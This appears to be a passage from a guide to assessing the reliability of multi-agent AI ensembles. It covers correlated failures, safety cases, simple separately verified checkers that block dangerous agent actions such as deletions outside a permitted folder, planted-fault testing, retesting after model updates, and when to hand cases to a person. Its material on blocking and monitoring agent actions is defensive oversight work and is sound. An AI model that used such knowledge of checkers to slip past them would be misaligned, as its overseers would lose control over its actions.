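Testing each agent separately and multiplying their failure rates does not work, although it would need far fewer cases than testing the whole ensemble. Butler and Finelli (1991) explain why in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They were writing at NASA about flight-control software, which might have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

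Suppose that three programs vote and each fails once in a million executions. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. But the actual probability that at least two fail is

P(1 and 2) + P(1 and 3) + P(2 and 3) − 2P(1, 2 and 3).

The individual failure rates do not determine any of these terms. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if failures are not assumed to be independent, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

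A long test without joint failures does not show that programs fail independently either. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably include no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

The same mistake is easy to make with agents. If three agents each erred on one case in 1,000 and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on three cases in a million. A test of 3,000 cases would produce about three errors per agent and perhaps no joint failures. That result would show only that the joint-failure rate is below one in 1,000, which is no better than a single agent's error rate.

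Butler and Finelli's argument is strongest for extremely rare failures. An engineer can run the test for an ensemble that may fail once in 1,000 cases.

### Other evidence for rare failures

When the required failure rate is too low to test directly, engineers can combine several kinds of evidence in a structured argument, often called a safety case. The argument sets out the claim, the evidence for each part and the remaining doubts. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that such claims are rarely certain, so assessors should also state their confidence in each one.

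Littlewood and Strigini argue that uncertainty about failures from design faults exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, though they acknowledge that some practitioners reject assigning probabilities to these failures as a waste of effort and an invitation to self-deception. A structured argument cannot make up for missing evidence, however, and in the early 1990s they found that even combined evidence fell several orders of magnitude short of some requirements.

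#### A simple, separately verified checker

A small program that can block dangerous actions allows a stronger argument. The UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant, for example, has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of software and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Either can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show that such a pair fails with probability of at most

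C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

P_A is the probability that the complex part fails on a given case. P_B is the probability that the simple part contains any relevant fault, and C covers causes common to both. If P_A is one in 1,000, P_B one in 100 and C one in 100,000, the bound is about two in 100,000.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because whether the simple part contains a fault does not depend on the case it receives, so a case that is hard for the complex part does not make such a fault more likely. The formula also assumes the worst case, in which a faulty simple part fails whenever the complex part does.

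An ensemble of learned agents could be the complex part, alongside a short program that, for instance, blocks any deletion outside a permitted folder. A reviewing language model could not replace that program, because nobody can credibly argue that such a model never fails. The program protects only against the actions its rules cover, and it may block some harmless ones.

Common causes still limit how low the bound can go. In the example, making both parts ten times better would only lower it to about one in 100,000. The checker must also be able to act when the main system malfunctions. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks still had plenty, because a faulty computer's commands never reached the pumps. A separate device could detect the low fuel level, but the aircraft used its warning only if both fuel computers had failed.

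#### Planted faults

Planted errors can expose masking and also reduce the number of test cases needed. Suppose the agent that finds hazard pages fetches the right page in all 300 ordinary requests. The engineer can then be 95% confident that it fetches a wrong page on less than 1% of requests. If the engineer then gives the readers 300 wrong pages and the system rejects them all, it probably misses less than 1% of such errors.

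Multiplying the two limits shows that a wrong page gets through on fewer than one request in 10,000, and this takes 600 test cases instead of 30,000. The calculation does not assume independence, because the engineer measured the miss rate on requests where the fault was present. Under the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which Littlewood and Rushby cite, the two doubts of 5% leave at least 90% confidence in the result.

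Kaur makes a similar case for tests that sharply separate good systems from bad ones. If a test flags a bad system 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, one clean result is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts. This comparison assumes that a bad system causes harm on one ordinary prompt in 1,000 and a good one does so half as often. But planted faults must be as hard to detect as real ones, and nobody can plant a misconception they have not thought of.

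### Keeping the claim valid in use

#### Comparing at equal cost

When an ensemble is compared with the best single agent, the single agent should get the same budget, including any repeated attempts that budget allows. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require several linked facts. Except at the smallest budget, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. With 500 tokens, for example, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 38.3% of one set of questions correctly by itself, and 31.9% when several copies split the budget and a judge chose among their answers.

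Tran and Kiela argue that messages between agents cannot contain more information about the answer than the material the agents started with, so a single agent that used all of it perfectly would do at least as well as the team. Real agents can overlook things in long or cluttered material, which may give a team an advantage. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) supports this distinction. Debate and two other team methods did not beat a vote that used the same amount of computation when every agent saw the whole question, but teams did better on a collection of documents too large for one agent to read.

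Combining different models can also outperform repeated sampling from the best single model at equal cost. The method in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) did so by 1.8 to 4.3 percentage points.

#### Measuring again after a change

A new model, prompt or tool can change which errors the agents share, even if each agent's accuracy stays the same. Providers also update hosted models without notice. For this reason, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, recorded the exact model identifier and time of every call when they tested fourteen models on medical questions.

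*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends running the old and new versions of an agent on the same cases and applying McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one version passes and the other fails. If the new version fixes 30 old failures and introduces 12 new ones, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

That improvement could still make an ensemble worse. In a group of three, the other two agents may have outvoted the old agent on all 30 cases it got wrong. If one of those two also fails in the same way on each of the 12 new cases, the majority gains 12 errors and loses none. The engineer therefore has to retest the whole ensemble and recount the joint failures.

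Small tests often cannot show whether a change is acceptable. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore uses three verdicts. A version passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required level, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If the required level is 95%, a version that succeeds in 97 of 100 trials gets an inconclusive result, while one that succeeds in 970 of 1,000 passes.

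Repairs can also make agents more alike. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, show that correcting all versions with the same test set can leave them with the same remaining faults. For example, if two versions share a fault that a random test set has a 50% chance of exposing, separate test sets leave it in both versions 25% of the time, but a common set leaves it in both 50% of the time. A common set may still be worth using if it can be much longer for the same cost. In either case, the final assessment needs cases that nobody used for repairs.

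#### Deciding when a person takes over

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) recommends handing a case to a person when the person is more likely than the system to be right, taking costs into account. The five-agent example with a 2% common cause illustrates this, assuming that a person errs on 2% of cases, a review costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $200.

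| Vote | System wrong | Expected saving per review, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 8.2% | $12.30 |
| 4–1 | 0.07% | none |
| 5–0 | 3.0% | $2.10 |

The person should take over only when the vote is 3–2. Reviewing 4–1 votes would add errors, and reviewing every unanimous vote would cost more than it saves.

This rule sends 5.5% of tasks to a person but misses the unanimous errors, so the engineer should also check a random sample of unanimous answers. For 100,000 tasks, a 1% sample of these answers would contain about 660, of which about 20 would be wrong. That is enough to notice if such errors become much more common.

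The engineer should choose the threshold before seeing the final test results. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of content moderation, did this, setting its agreement threshold at four agents out of five. The system's failure rate should also include the person's errors, which may be more frequent on cases where the agents disagree than on ordinary ones.

### A checklist for judging a claim

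Before accepting a reliability claim, a buyer or reviewer should ask for:

- a definition of failure and the mix of cases that the claim covers;
- every agent's result on every test case, with the number of joint failures;
- the number of independent cases, not just the number of runs;
- results for the complete system, including shared input steps, the voter and its fallbacks;
- a range for the failure rate, and how it changes when agents share more errors;
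- a comparison with the best single agent at equal cost;
- the model versions, the test date and the changes that require a new test.

A claim is probably weak if:

- it multiplies the agents' separate failure rates;
- it gives a very low failure rate after only a few hundred cases;
- it compares the ensemble with its average member;
- it treats agreement among the agents as proof that they are right;
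- the engineers repaired the agents using the same cases that they report as the final test;
- the grader is a model similar to the agents, and nobody has checked its verdicts.
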